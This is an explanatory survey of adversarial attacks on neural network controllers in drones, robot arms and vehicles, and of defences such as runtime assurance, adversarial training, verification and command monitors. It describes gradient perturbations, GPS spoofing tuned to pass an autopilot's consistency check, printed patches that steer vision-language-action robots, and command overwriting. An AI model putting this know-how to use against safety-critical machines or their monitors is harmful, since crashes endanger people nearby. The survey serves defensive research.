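# Adversarial attacks on neural network controllers, and whether runtime assurance can contain them

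## A neural network inside a feedback loop

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that computers control through sensors and actuators. Autopilots, industrial robots and power converters are examples. Engineers have traditionally written the control program themselves, using equations that describe the process, but they now often train a neural network to do part or all of the job. Such a network, called a neural network controller or learned policy, maps observations such as camera pixels or distance readings to commands such as steering angles or motor speeds. An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation of the network, or of anything it depends on, that makes the machine act against its operator's interests and, in the worst case, crash.

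Runtime assurance is a defence that supervises the network without changing it. During operation, a monitor checks whether the network's command is safe to execute. If it is not, a simpler, trusted fallback controller replaces or corrects it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) claim in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that if the mechanism's output is always verifiably safe, the whole system stays safe for all time, whichever controller the mechanism supervises. By this reasoning, the system should stay safe even when the network is under attack. Whether it does depends on what information the monitor has and which parts of the system the attacker can reach.

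### Plant, sensors, estimator, controller, actuators

Control engineers call the physical process the plant. Sensors measure it, usually incompletely and with some noise. A state estimator combines the readings, often using a model of the plant, to estimate the plant's state. The state is the set of quantities, such as position, speed and orientation, that determine what the plant will do next under a given command. The controller computes a command from the estimate, the actuators apply it, the plant responds, and the sensors measure again. Each pass through this loop takes one control period.

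*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes a racing drone that runs its whole feedback loop on board. The drone takes readings from a single camera and an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. One neural network picks out the racing gates in the image, and an estimator combines the result with the inertial readings and a model of the drone to estimate its state. A second network, with only three layers of 64 neurons, turns that estimate directly into motor commands 500 times a second. At a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the drone beat three human world champions and reached speeds of up to 100 km/h.

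Control periods vary with the plant and the hardware. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) describes an industrial wrench whose microcontroller runs both the estimator and the network at 1,000 Hz. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) control a balancing pendulum every 4 ms but a wheeled rover only every 100 ms, because the rover's laser range sensor delivers about ten scans a second. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that the body and its environment keep changing during sensing and computation, so a target that was right at the time of sensing can be out of date when the actuators respond.

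Gao and colleagues also stress that a physical agent's actions change its later observations. This is the main difference between attacking a controller and attacking a program that labels photographs. Mislabelling one photograph doesn't affect the next, but a wrong steering command moves the vehicle, and the controller must make its next decision from the new position. Feedback normally corrects such errors because they show up in the next sensor reading, but it can do so only if that reading is accurate.

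### How engineers train a policy, and why they want one

In reinforcement learning the network learns by trial and error. It tries commands, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called the reward after each one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard objective: find the policy with the highest expected value of

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

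where R₀, R₁ and so on are the successive rewards and the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Nesti and colleagues, for example, trained a neural network in simulated corridors to drive a rover. The network receives three distances (ahead, and 45 degrees to either side) and returns a forward speed and a turning rate. Its reward at each step was the distance gained towards the goal, minus 1. A collision subtracted 100 and ended the attempt, while reaching the end of the corridor in time added 300. Without the constant penalty of 1, the network might have learned early in training to stand still, since that avoids collisions. The trained network drove the real rover without further tuning.

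The other common training method is imitation, in which the network learns to reproduce the commands of an expert. The expert may be a person but is often a slower algorithm. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues, 2026) uses model predictive control as the expert. This method repeatedly solves an optimisation problem over a predicted trajectory. The simplest form of imitation, behavioural cloning, fits the network to recorded pairs of state and expert command. It suffers from covariate shift, in which small errors carry the plant into states that the recordings do not cover. A standard remedy, dataset aggregation (DAgger), lets the network control the plant, collects the expert's command for each state visited, adds these pairs to the data and trains the network again.

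The attraction of imitation is mostly speed. De Baecke and colleagues' expert made 1.4 decisions a second, too slow for a fast plant, while the network that imitated it ran at 1,000 a second and swung up and balanced a real pendulum. The gain was smaller in *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (2026), where a small network on a power-electronics platform took 5.3 microseconds per step and the original algorithm took 7.2, although the network could also imitate finer versions of the algorithm that would have been too slow to run. Reinforcement learning has the further appeal of not needing an expert. *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters* (2026) reports a controller that was trained this way and then compressed to fit the available hardware. Networks trained by reinforcement learning have also become the state of the art where the physics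 is hard to write down, as with a drone at racing speed, according to Bahnam and colleagues.

### Safety as a separate requirement

Neither training method makes safety a hard constraint. The rover's reward function penalizes collisions, but a behavior that earns enough reward could in principle be worth an occasional crash. De Baecke and colleagues note that a network trained simply to imitate a predictive controller is not guaranteed to stay within the limits that the original respected.

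Engineers therefore specify safety separately, as a condition on the state x. Each safety requirement is represented by a function, φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on, that is zero or positive exactly when the requirement holds. The safe set is the set of states where all these functions are zero or positive. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart, where φ is the distance between them minus 30. (They call this set the "constraint set" and use "safe set" for a smaller one.) Task performance is everything else the operator cares about, such as lap time, fuel or comfort, so a racing drone that finishes last without hitting anything is still safe.

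Being in the safe set means only that the plant is safe at the present moment. In another example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour is still in the safe set because it has not hit the wall, but it cannot stop in time. A useful guarantee has to concern the smaller recoverable set, the states from which the fallback controller can keep the plant safe from then on.

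Testing every possible input could show that a policy never leaves the safe set, but this is feasible only when there are few inputs. The rover has three distances, and if each is divided into 100 steps, there are a million possible inputs, which a computer can try. But an image of 8 by 16 pixels, which is very small for a camera, has 128 values, and with 256 brightness levels for each there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images. De Baecke and colleagues raise the same objection to a rival training method that checks the policy on a grid of tasks, since the grid grows combinatorially with the number of dimensions. Testing only a sample of inputs is also impractical when the required standard is high. Commercial aviation considers a failure extremely improbable if it occurs about once in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would need to fly for about 114,000 years to accumulate that many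 hours.

Simulation makes testing easier, but only for conditions the simulator models. Bahnam and colleagues flew each of their racing networks 100 times in simulation with randomly altered drone properties. The simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but the crash rates were less accurate because the simulator did not accurately reproduce the vision-based estimator's errors, which sometimes caused the real crashes. Researchers have mathematically proved some networks safe, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that these systems are often too complex for such proofs. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), which concerns neural controllers for satellites, recommends runtime assurance for controllers that are too complex to verify completely before use.

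### Small changes that someone has chosen

Even a very long test record would provide little evidence of how a controller behaves under attack. Ordinary tests sample the conditions that the world or the simulator happens to supply, whereas an attacker searches for the unusual conditions in which the controller fails.

The simplest attack of this kind is a bounded perturbation. Let f be the network and y its input, a list of numbers. The attacker adds a small change δ to y, so the network computes f(y + δ) instead of f(y). No entry of δ may exceed ε in size, a limit called the attack budget. The attacker looks for the δ within this budget that moves the output furthest or brings it closest to a chosen value.

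Simple arithmetic largely explains how a tiny change can have a large effect. Take a single artificial neuron that adds up 128 inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and let ε be 0.021. Random errors of that size mostly cancel, shifting the sum by about 0.24 (the square root of 128, times ε). An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can raise every input with a positive weight and lower every other one, so that all the changes push the sum in the same direction. The sum then shifts by 128 × 0.021, or about 2.7, more than ten times as far. The advantage grows with the number of inputs. Real networks are not linear, but Wu and colleagues give a similar explanation. They trace the weakness to the network's dependence on local gradients, which nonlinear features amplify, and find it most pronounced when the input has many dimensions.

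In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) used the same budget of 0.021 per pixel to attack a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from runway images of 8 by 16 pixels, and a short formula computed the steering every 0.1 s. Without interference, the system provably kept the aircraft on the runway from most starting points. With the altered pixels, it steered the aircraft off the runway. This is one simulated trajectory, so it shows that such a failure can happen but not how often. The attack made the network's estimates wrong, and the steering formula worked as designed on those wrong values. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites early experiments in which small changes to the input also had large effects on a learned policy's behaviour.

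How an attacker finds the right change depends on what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the system fully, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about it and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between and might, for instance, know the network's architecture but not its weights. A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction to change each input. A black-box attacker has to estimate it from repeated queries, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 to fool a classifier. That figure does not carry over directly to a controller, because a moving vehicle's camera image keeps changing while the attacker tests variations on it.

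An attacker can get round this difficulty by training a substitute network, working out an attack on it, and then using that attack on the real target, where it often succeeds too. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that imitation learning can supply the substitute if the attacker has recorded observations and actions or can query the policy. Engineers use the same technique to make a fast copy of a slow controller. Keeping the weights secret makes an attack more work, but it would be unwise to rest a safety case on it. NIST studies white-box attacks, despite their strong assumptions, to test systems against the worst case, and it observes that defences tested only against weak attackers have a history of failing against stronger ones.

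An attacker needs access as well as knowledge. Wu and colleagues list five targets: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. An attacker can falsify the observations the controller receives or the commands it sends. Attacking through the physical environment may not require breaking into any computer; *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) cites changed payloads and resonant vibration, which can push a robot or drone beyond the conditions its controller was designed for. An attacker with access during training can corrupt the rewards or the data. The stored weights of the finished network are also a target, and *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions work on altering them directly.

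### A vehicle and an obstacle

A single vehicle on a straight road illustrates most of this. It travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and a range sensor measures the gap between them. The state is the gap and the speed, and the vehicle is in the safe set as long as the gap is greater than zero. Every 0.1 s the controller receives a reading and issues a command, which holds until the next decision. The learned policy, trained to make good progress, may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Full braking slows the vehicle at 8 m/s². Nesti and colleagues' rover is a similar real vehicle, though much slower, with a laser range sensor and the same control period.

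A vehicle at speed v that brakes at a constant rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 m/s and a braking rate of 8 m/s², that is 20²/(2 × 8), or 25 metres. A vehicle at this speed with less than 25 metres to go is still in the safe set, but braking can no longer prevent the collision.

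## Attacks on what the controller observes

In an observation attack, the attacker changes only the measurements that reach the policy, not the network, the plant or the actuators. Suppose the range sensor on this vehicle reports the gap as 5 metres longer than it is, and the learned policy brakes fully once the reading falls to 27 metres. Braking then starts with at most 22 metres of road left, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 7 m/s (25 km/h) or more, even though the policy responded correctly to the reading it received.

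### What counts as success

Let xₜ be the state at step t and yₜ the observation that the sensors produce. The attacker adds a change δₜ, so the network f computes the command uₜ = f(yₜ + δₜ), and the plant moves to a new state that depends on xₜ and uₜ. The safety margin m(x) is the smallest of the values φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on. For the vehicle it is simply the gap. The attacker chooses the whole sequence of changes δ₀, δ₁, δ₂ and so on, each within the attack budget, to minimise

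J = the smallest value of m(xₜ) over all steps t.

The attack succeeds if J falls below zero, because the plant has then left the safe set at some moment, however briefly.

By this definition, a wrong command alone is not a successful attack. If one false reading makes the vehicle accelerate at 3 m/s² for a single control period when it should have braked, the vehicle needs about 2.8 metres more to stop. The extra distance is harmless with 40 metres to go but causes a crash with 26.

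Most published experiments don't measure J. The usual formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process described by Wu and colleagues, is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with an adversary placed between the true state and the policy. It measures damage by lost reward. Experiments on robot arms mostly count failed tasks. An arm that fails to put a bottle in a pot may not have hit anything, so these failure rates are not crash rates. They are also little evidence of what an attacker who aimed at collisions could achieve.

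### Noise, unfamiliar scenes and real disturbances

Machines also fail without being attacked, and a careful experiment separates those failures from the ones an attacker causes. Sensor noise is the simplest case, since random errors largely cancel over time and within a single observation.

The effects of an attack are harder to separate from those of unfamiliar conditions. Many recent experiments concern vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The attacker typically places a printed patch in view of the camera. But the model has never seen the patch before, so it might fail whatever is printed on it. *VLAGuard* (2026) tested this in simulation with OpenVLA, a widely studied model of this type. The model failed 23.2% of its tasks without a patch, 49.5% with a randomly patterned patch and 100% with an optimised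 one. About a third of the increase therefore came from the presence of an unfamiliar object. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) made a similar comparison. In its physical setting, the failure rate was 23.5% with no patch, 39.5% with an ordinary patch and 79.3% with an optimised one, even though the attacker had only black-box access.

A real disturbance, such as a gust of wind, changes the plant, and feedback can correct for it. Corrections based on a falsified reading, however, may push the plant further from where it should be. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* treats attacks on the dynamics, such as added forces or altered physical parameters, as a separate family from attacks on observations.

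### How an error travels round the loop

A plant whose state is a single number shows the effect. Let its next state be

x′ = 1.1x + u

where the target is x = 0. Without control, any deviation grows by 10% at each step. The controller u = −0.6x changes this to x′ = 0.5x, so deviations halve at each step instead.

Now the attacker adds a constant error d to the reading. The command becomes u = −0.6(x + d), and the next state is x′ = 0.5x − 0.6d. The plant settles where x′ = x, at x = −1.2d, which is 1.2 times the error away from its target, in the opposite direction from the error. The reading there is −1.2d + d = −0.2d, so the plant's measured distance from its target is only one sixth of the true distance.

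That damage is limited, but a neural network responds more strongly in some regions than in others. Suppose the attacker moves the readings into a region where the network's response steepens from 0.6 to 2.2. The loop then multiplies each deviation by 1.1 − 2.2 = −1.1. Each correction overshoots, so the deviation changes sign and grows by 10% at each step, reaching 2.6 times its original size after ten steps, even if the attacker doesn't increase the error. The growth continues until the plant leaves the steep region.

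The timing of errors also matters, even in a stable loop. With a response of 2.0, the multiplier is −0.9, so deviations slowly die out. A constant error d moves the resting point by only about 1.05d. If the attacker instead flips the sign of the error at every step, each error pushes the plant in the direction it is already swinging, and the deviation builds up to 20d. Errors of the same size with random signs give a typical deviation of about 4.6d.

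Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, demonstrated this on a simulated cart-pole, where a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. Their controller was a small network with 16 neurons in each hidden layer, and the measured angle could be off by up to 0.07 degrees. In a million steps of random errors, the pole never strayed more than about 0.07 degrees. They then computed which sign the error should have at each step to push the pole furthest, and applied that sequence for 50 seconds. The deviation reached 0.44 degrees, six times the random maximum and 29 standard deviations from the random average. A tilt of 0.44 degrees hardly endangers the pole, but the ratio matters because a tester who relied on the random steps would have greatly underestimated how far the pole could deviate.

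### How attackers compute the change

The simplest attacks target one time step at a time. The fast gradient sign method calculates how each entry of the observation affects a loss, such as the distance between the network's command and the one it would have given without the attack, then shifts every entry by the full budget in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent repeats the calculation in smaller steps. The saliency attack changes only the few most influential entries. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) dates the first systematic demonstration on learned policies to 2017.

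Mohan and colleagues compared the three methods on simulated lunar landing and highway driving. They averaged the reward over budgets from 0 to 0.05 and divided it by the reward without an attack, so a score of 1 means no loss of reward. One landing policy scored 0.97 under the single-step attack but 0.59 under the iterated one. The single-step attack did more harm to another landing policy, trained with a different algorithm (0.79 against 0.85). None of the driving policies scored below 0.96 without a defence, but these scores may overstate how robust the policies are. One of them scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence, as a policy would if it gave much the same command whatever it observed. An average reward can also conceal a rare collision.

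One-step attacks change the command without regard to whether the new command is dangerous. To judge the danger, an attacker can use a value estimate, which predicts the total future reward after a given command in a given state. Many training algorithms produce one as a by-product. The attacker looks for the change to the observation that makes the policy choose the command with the lowest predicted value. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes an early attack of this kind, which raised the probability of the worst available action. Such an attack is a limited test of safety because it targets low reward, and if the reward gives little weight to collisions, the attack may do little to cause them.

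In a planned attack, the attacker looks further ahead and chooses the whole sequence of changes together, as in the cart-pole experiment. This requires a model of the plant, which the attacker can learn from data. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) traces this approach to 2019.

Other attackers act only at a few chosen moments, an idea that goes back to 2017. A second of false readings just before the braking point can cause a crash, while false readings 200 metres from the obstacle have no effect if the sensor recovers in time. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) shows how an attacker should plan attacks that may fail. In its example, a self-driving car moves between states such as lane keeping, passing, decelerating and parking, and the attacker wants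 it to stop. In each state, an attempt to force a particular action succeeds with a known probability. If it fails, the car does what it would have done anyway. The attacker finds the best plan by solving a Markov decision process over the car's states.

The attacker's best move can depend on sensors that the car is not currently using. During lane keeping, for example, the attacker should push the car into parking rather than deceleration if the parking sensors will be easier to spoof later. If the car tends to drive around obstacles, one phantom obstacle will not stop it, so the attacker may have to simulate a blockage across several lanes. Choi and colleagues present this as work in progress, with worked examples but no experiment on a vehicle.

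Finally, the attacker can train a network to carry out the attack. Once the victim's policy is fixed, finding the best attack is a reinforcement learning problem. The attacking network observes the state, outputs a change to the observation and receives a reward when the victim does badly. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* notes that this works with black-box access, since the attacker needs no gradients from the victim. The attacker does need many trials, and therefore, in practice, a simulator. To cause crashes, an attacker could reward the network for lowering J, and this attack would come closest to the definition above.

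### False positions and ranges

An attacker outside the machine has to alter what its sensors measure. Satellite navigation is an easy target because civilian signals carry no authentication. A transmitter whose signal is stronger than the satellites' can make the receiver lock onto it and compute a false position.

Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, attacked a drone policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy's inputs are a depth image, which shows the distance to whatever is ahead, and the distance and direction to the destination. The attacker doesn't need to falsify the depth image, which would be hard. The same network handles both navigation and obstacle avoidance, so a false position can change its command even when an obstacle is close. In the basic attack, the attacker waits until the drone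 is near an obstacle, tests many false positions on the policy and transmits one that leads to a collision.

The drone's autopilot, the widely used PX4, makes this harder because it compares each position reading with its own prediction and rejects readings that differ too much. If it has to reject them for long, it treats the sensor as faulty or under attack. Jung and colleagues therefore limited the attacker to false readings that pass this check, and report that the attack remained feasible. The check limits how far each false reading can shift the position estimate, but not how far the estimate can shift over many readings. Suppose the autopilot accepts discrepancies of up to 2 metres and corrects its estimate by a tenth of the discrepancy at each update. An attacker who always reports a position 2 metres to the left of the prediction then moves the estimate 20 centimetres to the left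 with each update.

Small position errors can be dangerous when several machines react to one another. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) points out that most defences ignore errors of up to 10 metres, because ordinary satellite positioning is no more accurate than that. A lone drone often stays safe despite such an error. In a swarm, each drone adjusts its motion to its neighbours, so one false position can lead to collisions among the others, whether or not the controllers are neural networks.

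Range sensors can be deceived in a similar way. A lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, so an attacker who sends other pulses can create a phantom obstacle or make a real one appear at the wrong distance. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers manipulated lidar and camera inputs, even in vehicles that combined several sensors.

An attacker can manipulate a sensor without seeing its data. In *Towards Adversarial Control Loops in Sensor Attacks*, Tu, Rampazzi and Hei (2022) disturbed the motion sensors of a self-balancing scooter from outside and used the scooter's visible response to adjust the interfering signal, in effect building a second feedback loop around the scooter's own. The scooter had a conventional controller, but the method treats the target as a black box, so it would apply equally to a neural controller.

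### Altered camera scenes

In a patch attack, the attacker can change pixels only within a small region of the image, but can change them by as much as a printer can reproduce. The same patch must keep working as the robot moves and its camera image shifts.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, considered an attacker who sees only the beginning of a task. The attacker can query the model and use some of its internal information but cannot alter its weights or commands. Their method uses the first few dozen frames to find the part of the image the model gives most weight, then designs a patch for that spot. The patch is meant to draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to turn the arm in the direction that bends its path most sharply.

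When the patch was made using 30 frames, OpenVLA failed 73% to 91% of simulated tasks, depending on the type of task. These figures include tasks it would have failed without the patch. In the first frame after the patch appeared, the commanded direction usually changed by 30 to 60 degrees. Feedback sometimes let the arm recover, mainly in short, tightly constrained movements where it could correct small deviations before the end. Compressing the images lowered the average failure rate only from 81% to 79%, and blurring them lowered it only to 80%.

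They then printed an 18-centimetre patch and mounted it facing an overhead camera above a real arm. Over 50 trials per condition, the success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. The baseline trials used no patch, so part of the drop may be due to the unfamiliar object. That is unlikely to explain all of it, given the size of the drop and the simulated results with random patches.

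A patch can also make a robot move as the attacker chooses. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a printed patch drove a real arm to a chosen position and held it there. When the experimenters removed the patch, the arm resumed its task, and when they put it back, the arm returned to the chosen position. This control would be dangerous if the position were close to a person, although holding still does not in itself break a safety requirement. *TRAP* (2026) attacked a model that reasons through intermediate steps before it moves. A patch lying on the table corrupted at least one of those steps in 13 of 15 trials. When the patch served as a tablecloth, with objects partly covering it, the attack succeeded in 19 of 50 trials.

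The attacker also does not need a separate patch for each robot. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) optimised patches against a single source policy and reports that they also worked on others, in tests covering five policies and four sets of tasks. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a universal attack that works across different model designs and on real robots. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on a publicly available model and use it against a robot whose software is secret.

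### Training the policy against the attack

The most direct defence is adversarial training, which trains the policy against an attacker. The aim is to find the network weights that maximise expected reward under the worst attack within the budget. This problem usually can't be solved exactly, so engineers approximate the worst attack. They may perturb each observation with a gradient method, or alternate between training the policy and training a network to attack it. Regularisation, a related approach, penalises the policy for changing its command sharply when the observation changes slightly. In the scalar example, this would help keep the response below 2.1, above which the loop becomes unstable.

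Attacks on observations limit what any training can achieve. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* cites a result that there may be no policy that is best in every state once an attacker can alter the observations. Two different states can then produce the same reading, and a command that suits one may be wrong for the other.

In practice, the main weakness is that the policy learns to resist only the attacks it meets in training. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that early robust methods failed against stronger attackers, so researchers began training the policy and the attacker in alternation. This requires a second reinforcement learning process, and because the policy keeps changing, the attacker is always training against an outdated version of it.

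*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) gives an example of poor transfer. In its simulations, a drone flew among moving obstacles while an attacker supplied a fixed false satellite position. The best of the existing robust policies completed only 20 to 24% of its missions, fewer than a policy with no robust training. The paper's own method trains a policy against gradient-based attacks of gradually increasing strength and limits how much its value estimates can drift between stages. This policy completed 99 to 100% of its missions, although its training included no false satellite positions.

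So robustness can carry over to a new kind of attack, but the proof by Panda and colleagues bounds the loss of performance only if the new attack leaves the errors in the value estimates close to what they were at the end of training. An engineer cannot check that condition for an attack that nobody has yet devised, and a bound on lost performance doesn't ensure that the drone avoids every obstacle.

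Filtering the observations avoids retraining but can do more harm than the attack. In the benchmark by Mohan and colleagues, averaging the last three observations raised the weakest landing policy's score from 0.59 to 0.75. The same filter cut a driving policy's score from 1.00 to about 0.54, presumably because up-to-date readings matter in traffic. A detector that replaced suspicious observations with earlier ones performed even worse, leaving some landing policies with negative scores. The simulated attacker took only the policy into account, so the benchmark did not test the filters against attacks designed with them in mind.

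### Proving the loop safe in advance

The goal of offline verification is to prove, before the machine goes into service, that no attack within the budget can drive the plant out of the safe set. Wang, Weng and Daniel do this by looking for a set of states that the plant cannot leave once inside.

The scalar plant shows how the proof works. Suppose a verification tool has established that for any reading y, the network's command differs from −0.6y by at most 0.1|y|. Let the attacker's error be at most ε, and assume for the moment that the state is within a distance X of the target. The reading is then at most X + ε in size. One step later the distance from the target is at most

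0.5X + 0.6ε + 0.1(X + ε) = 0.6X + 0.7ε.

This is no greater than X if X is at least 1.75ε. A plant that starts within 1.75ε of the target therefore stays there, whatever errors the attacker chooses. If the tool could show only that the command is within 0.5|y| of −0.6y, the bound after one step would be X + 1.1ε, which is always greater than X, so the proof would fail. The plant could still be safe, because the bound may be too loose.

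On the cart-pole, this method proved that the pole would stay within 0.7 degrees under measurement errors of up to 0.074 degrees. That limit is 5.3 times the largest that an older technique, which describes the whole network by a single maximum slope, could handle. The planned attack reached 0.44 degrees with errors of 0.07 degrees, so the true worst case for errors of that size lies between 0.44 and 0.7 degrees. The guarantee covers every sequence of errors over unlimited time, which testing cannot do.

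The guarantee holds only under the assumptions of the proof. The budget must be right, and the engineer needs a linear model of the plant with a known bound on its error. A model learned from 100 short simulated runs gave nearly the same result as the true one, which makes the second requirement easier to meet. Network size is a greater obstacle. Exact verification is NP-complete, so no known method keeps computing time from growing steeply as networks get larger. Faster methods calculate looser bounds, which can be too loose for the proof to succeed. OpenVLA has about seven billion weights, compared with a few hundred in the cart-pole network. The method also assumes that the measurements depend linearly on the state, which is true of a pole's angle but not of a camera image of a cluttered table.

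*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proves a weaker guarantee for camera-guided robots, but needs no model of the plant. It assumes that the adversarial patch fits inside a square of known size. The method uses a set of blank masks, each covering a different part of the image, placed so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. It accepts a command computed from an image with one mask only if adding any second mask from the set changes the command very little. Since one of those second masks hides the patch, the accepted command must be close to one that the patch could not have influenced.

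This holds for any pattern on the patch, but it guarantees only that the command is close to what the policy would have chosen with the patch hidden, which may itself be unsafe. In ten trials per condition on a real arm, the policy succeeded nine times without a patch and four times with one. The defence raised this to six, and in three of those every command passed the test. Certifying against larger patches lowered the success rate, because each mask had to cover more of the scene or more masks were needed. The procedure also takes more computing time. With a grid of 64 masks, it needs at least 65 evaluations of the network for each decision, and as many as 4,160 if it has to try every pair. An arm that plans several movements at a time may be able to wait for that, but the racing drone needs a new command every 2 milliseconds.

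## Attacks on the command, the surroundings and the training of the controller

Robust training, masking and offline proofs protect the path from the sensors to the network. They don't help against an attacker who leaves the readings intact but alters the command after the network issues it, or who tampers with the network before installation. Some of these attacks are easier for a monitor to contain than a false reading, because the monitor still receives accurate readings of the plant. Others take effect at a point where the monitor can no longer intervene.

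### Commands changed on the way to the actuators

Suppose the vehicle's range sensor is accurate and the learned policy commands full braking 27 metres from the obstacle, 2 metres earlier than necessary. If an attacker weakens the braking from 8 to 6 m/s², the vehicle needs 33 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 31 km/h. Feedback can't correct this because the policy already commands maximum braking. Wu and colleagues note that attacks on commands often get past defences that examine observations, and that small deviations can add up.

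Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026), in *ASGARD*, studied attacks on the commands of a simulated drone's controller. The policy writes its commands to memory, and an attacker who has exploited a software flaw can overwrite them before the actuators read them. Engineers can keep the network's weights in read-only memory because they don't change during flight, but the policy writes new commands at every step, so those need writable memory.

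The attacker added an error to either one or all of four commands: pitch, roll, thrust, and a factor that scales the overall speed. When one command was false, an ordinary reinforcement learning policy completed 40.5% of its missions on average and crashed in 47%. It crashed in 80% of missions with false roll commands, but in only 3% with false thrust commands. When all four commands were false, it crashed in every mission. A policy that earlier researchers had trained to withstand false sensor readings did only slightly better against single false commands (50% completed, 36.5% crashed) and also crashed every time when all four were false.

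Salehi and Pattabiraman's defence is a second, small network between the policy and the motors. It uses the drone's recent motion and a prediction of its next state to judge each incoming command, and passes on a corrected one. With this monitor, the drone completed 95% of missions under single false commands and never crashed. When all four commands were false, it completed 67% and crashed in 10%. When the monitor had been trained against false pitch commands only, the drone still completed 77% of missions in which the attacker altered one of the other three commands. But a learned monitor has no proof of correctness, and the corrected command still has to travel from the monitor to the motors. Putting the monitor next to the motors shortens that path but doesn't remove it.

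Checking commands just before they take effect also takes time. *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (2023) moves the check into a protected part of the processor that the rest of the software cannot alter. On one machine the controller ran every 200 milliseconds, but checking all four motor commands took 261 milliseconds, so the system checks a random selection. If it can check two commands out of three, a single false command goes unchecked a third of the time, and one that the attacker repeats for five periods goes unchecked throughout only once in 243 attempts. Random checking therefore protects well against a slow attack, but less well near the edge of the recoverable set, where a single period of wrong acceleration can make a crash unavoidable.

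### Pushes and provocations

An attacker can also act on the machine physically, without falsifying any reading or command. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a network to push a simulated four-legged robot as it walked. The pushes could reach 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, about a fifth of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot. Four standard tests with random pushes of up to the same strength produced no falls in 1,000 trials, whereas the trained attacker made the robot fall every time. Only three of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics made it fall, though each had five minutes and could also override some of the robot's steering commands.

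Shi and colleagues had to train the attacker specifically to cause falls. When they trained it only to reduce the policy's reward, it failed to make the robot fall. Much of that reward measured how accurately the robot followed its commanded speed, so the attacker could reduce the reward more by disrupting the robot's walking than by making it fall. This supports the doubt about published attacks that measure damage by lost reward.

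A stronger policy, which had guided a robot through an underground competition, withstood each of three attacks alone: pushes of up to 15 newtons on the robot's feet, errors of up to 3 degrees in its estimated orientation, and malicious steering commands. Any two of these together made the robot fall in simulation. On the real robot, steering commands combined with orientation errors made it lose balance when the errors reached 3 degrees, but not at 2 degrees. The robot's estimator was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees on flat ground without any attack.

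Once retrained against these attacks, the policy withstood new attackers, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. In a simpler experiment, though, Shi and colleagues retrained a policy against pushes from one side only, and the next attacker succeeded by pushing from the other.

Other road users can cause an accident without tampering with the vehicle. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s when a car doing 10 m/s pulls in 15 metres ahead and brakes at 8 m/s². The car stops after about 6 metres. The vehicle needs 25 metres to stop and has only 21, so it hits the car even if it brakes fully at once. The car's manoeuvre has taken the vehicle out of its recoverable set. A monitor therefore has to assume some limit on what others will do, and an attacker can try to exceed that limit.

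Attackers can learn this kind of behaviour by trial and error. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that if everyone except the attacker's agents follows a fixed policy, changes in the surroundings depend only on what the attacker's agents do. The attacker can therefore train these agents in the same way as it would train a network to falsify readings. The paper lists three ways a driving agent can fail as a result: colliding, running out of time or driving against the traffic.

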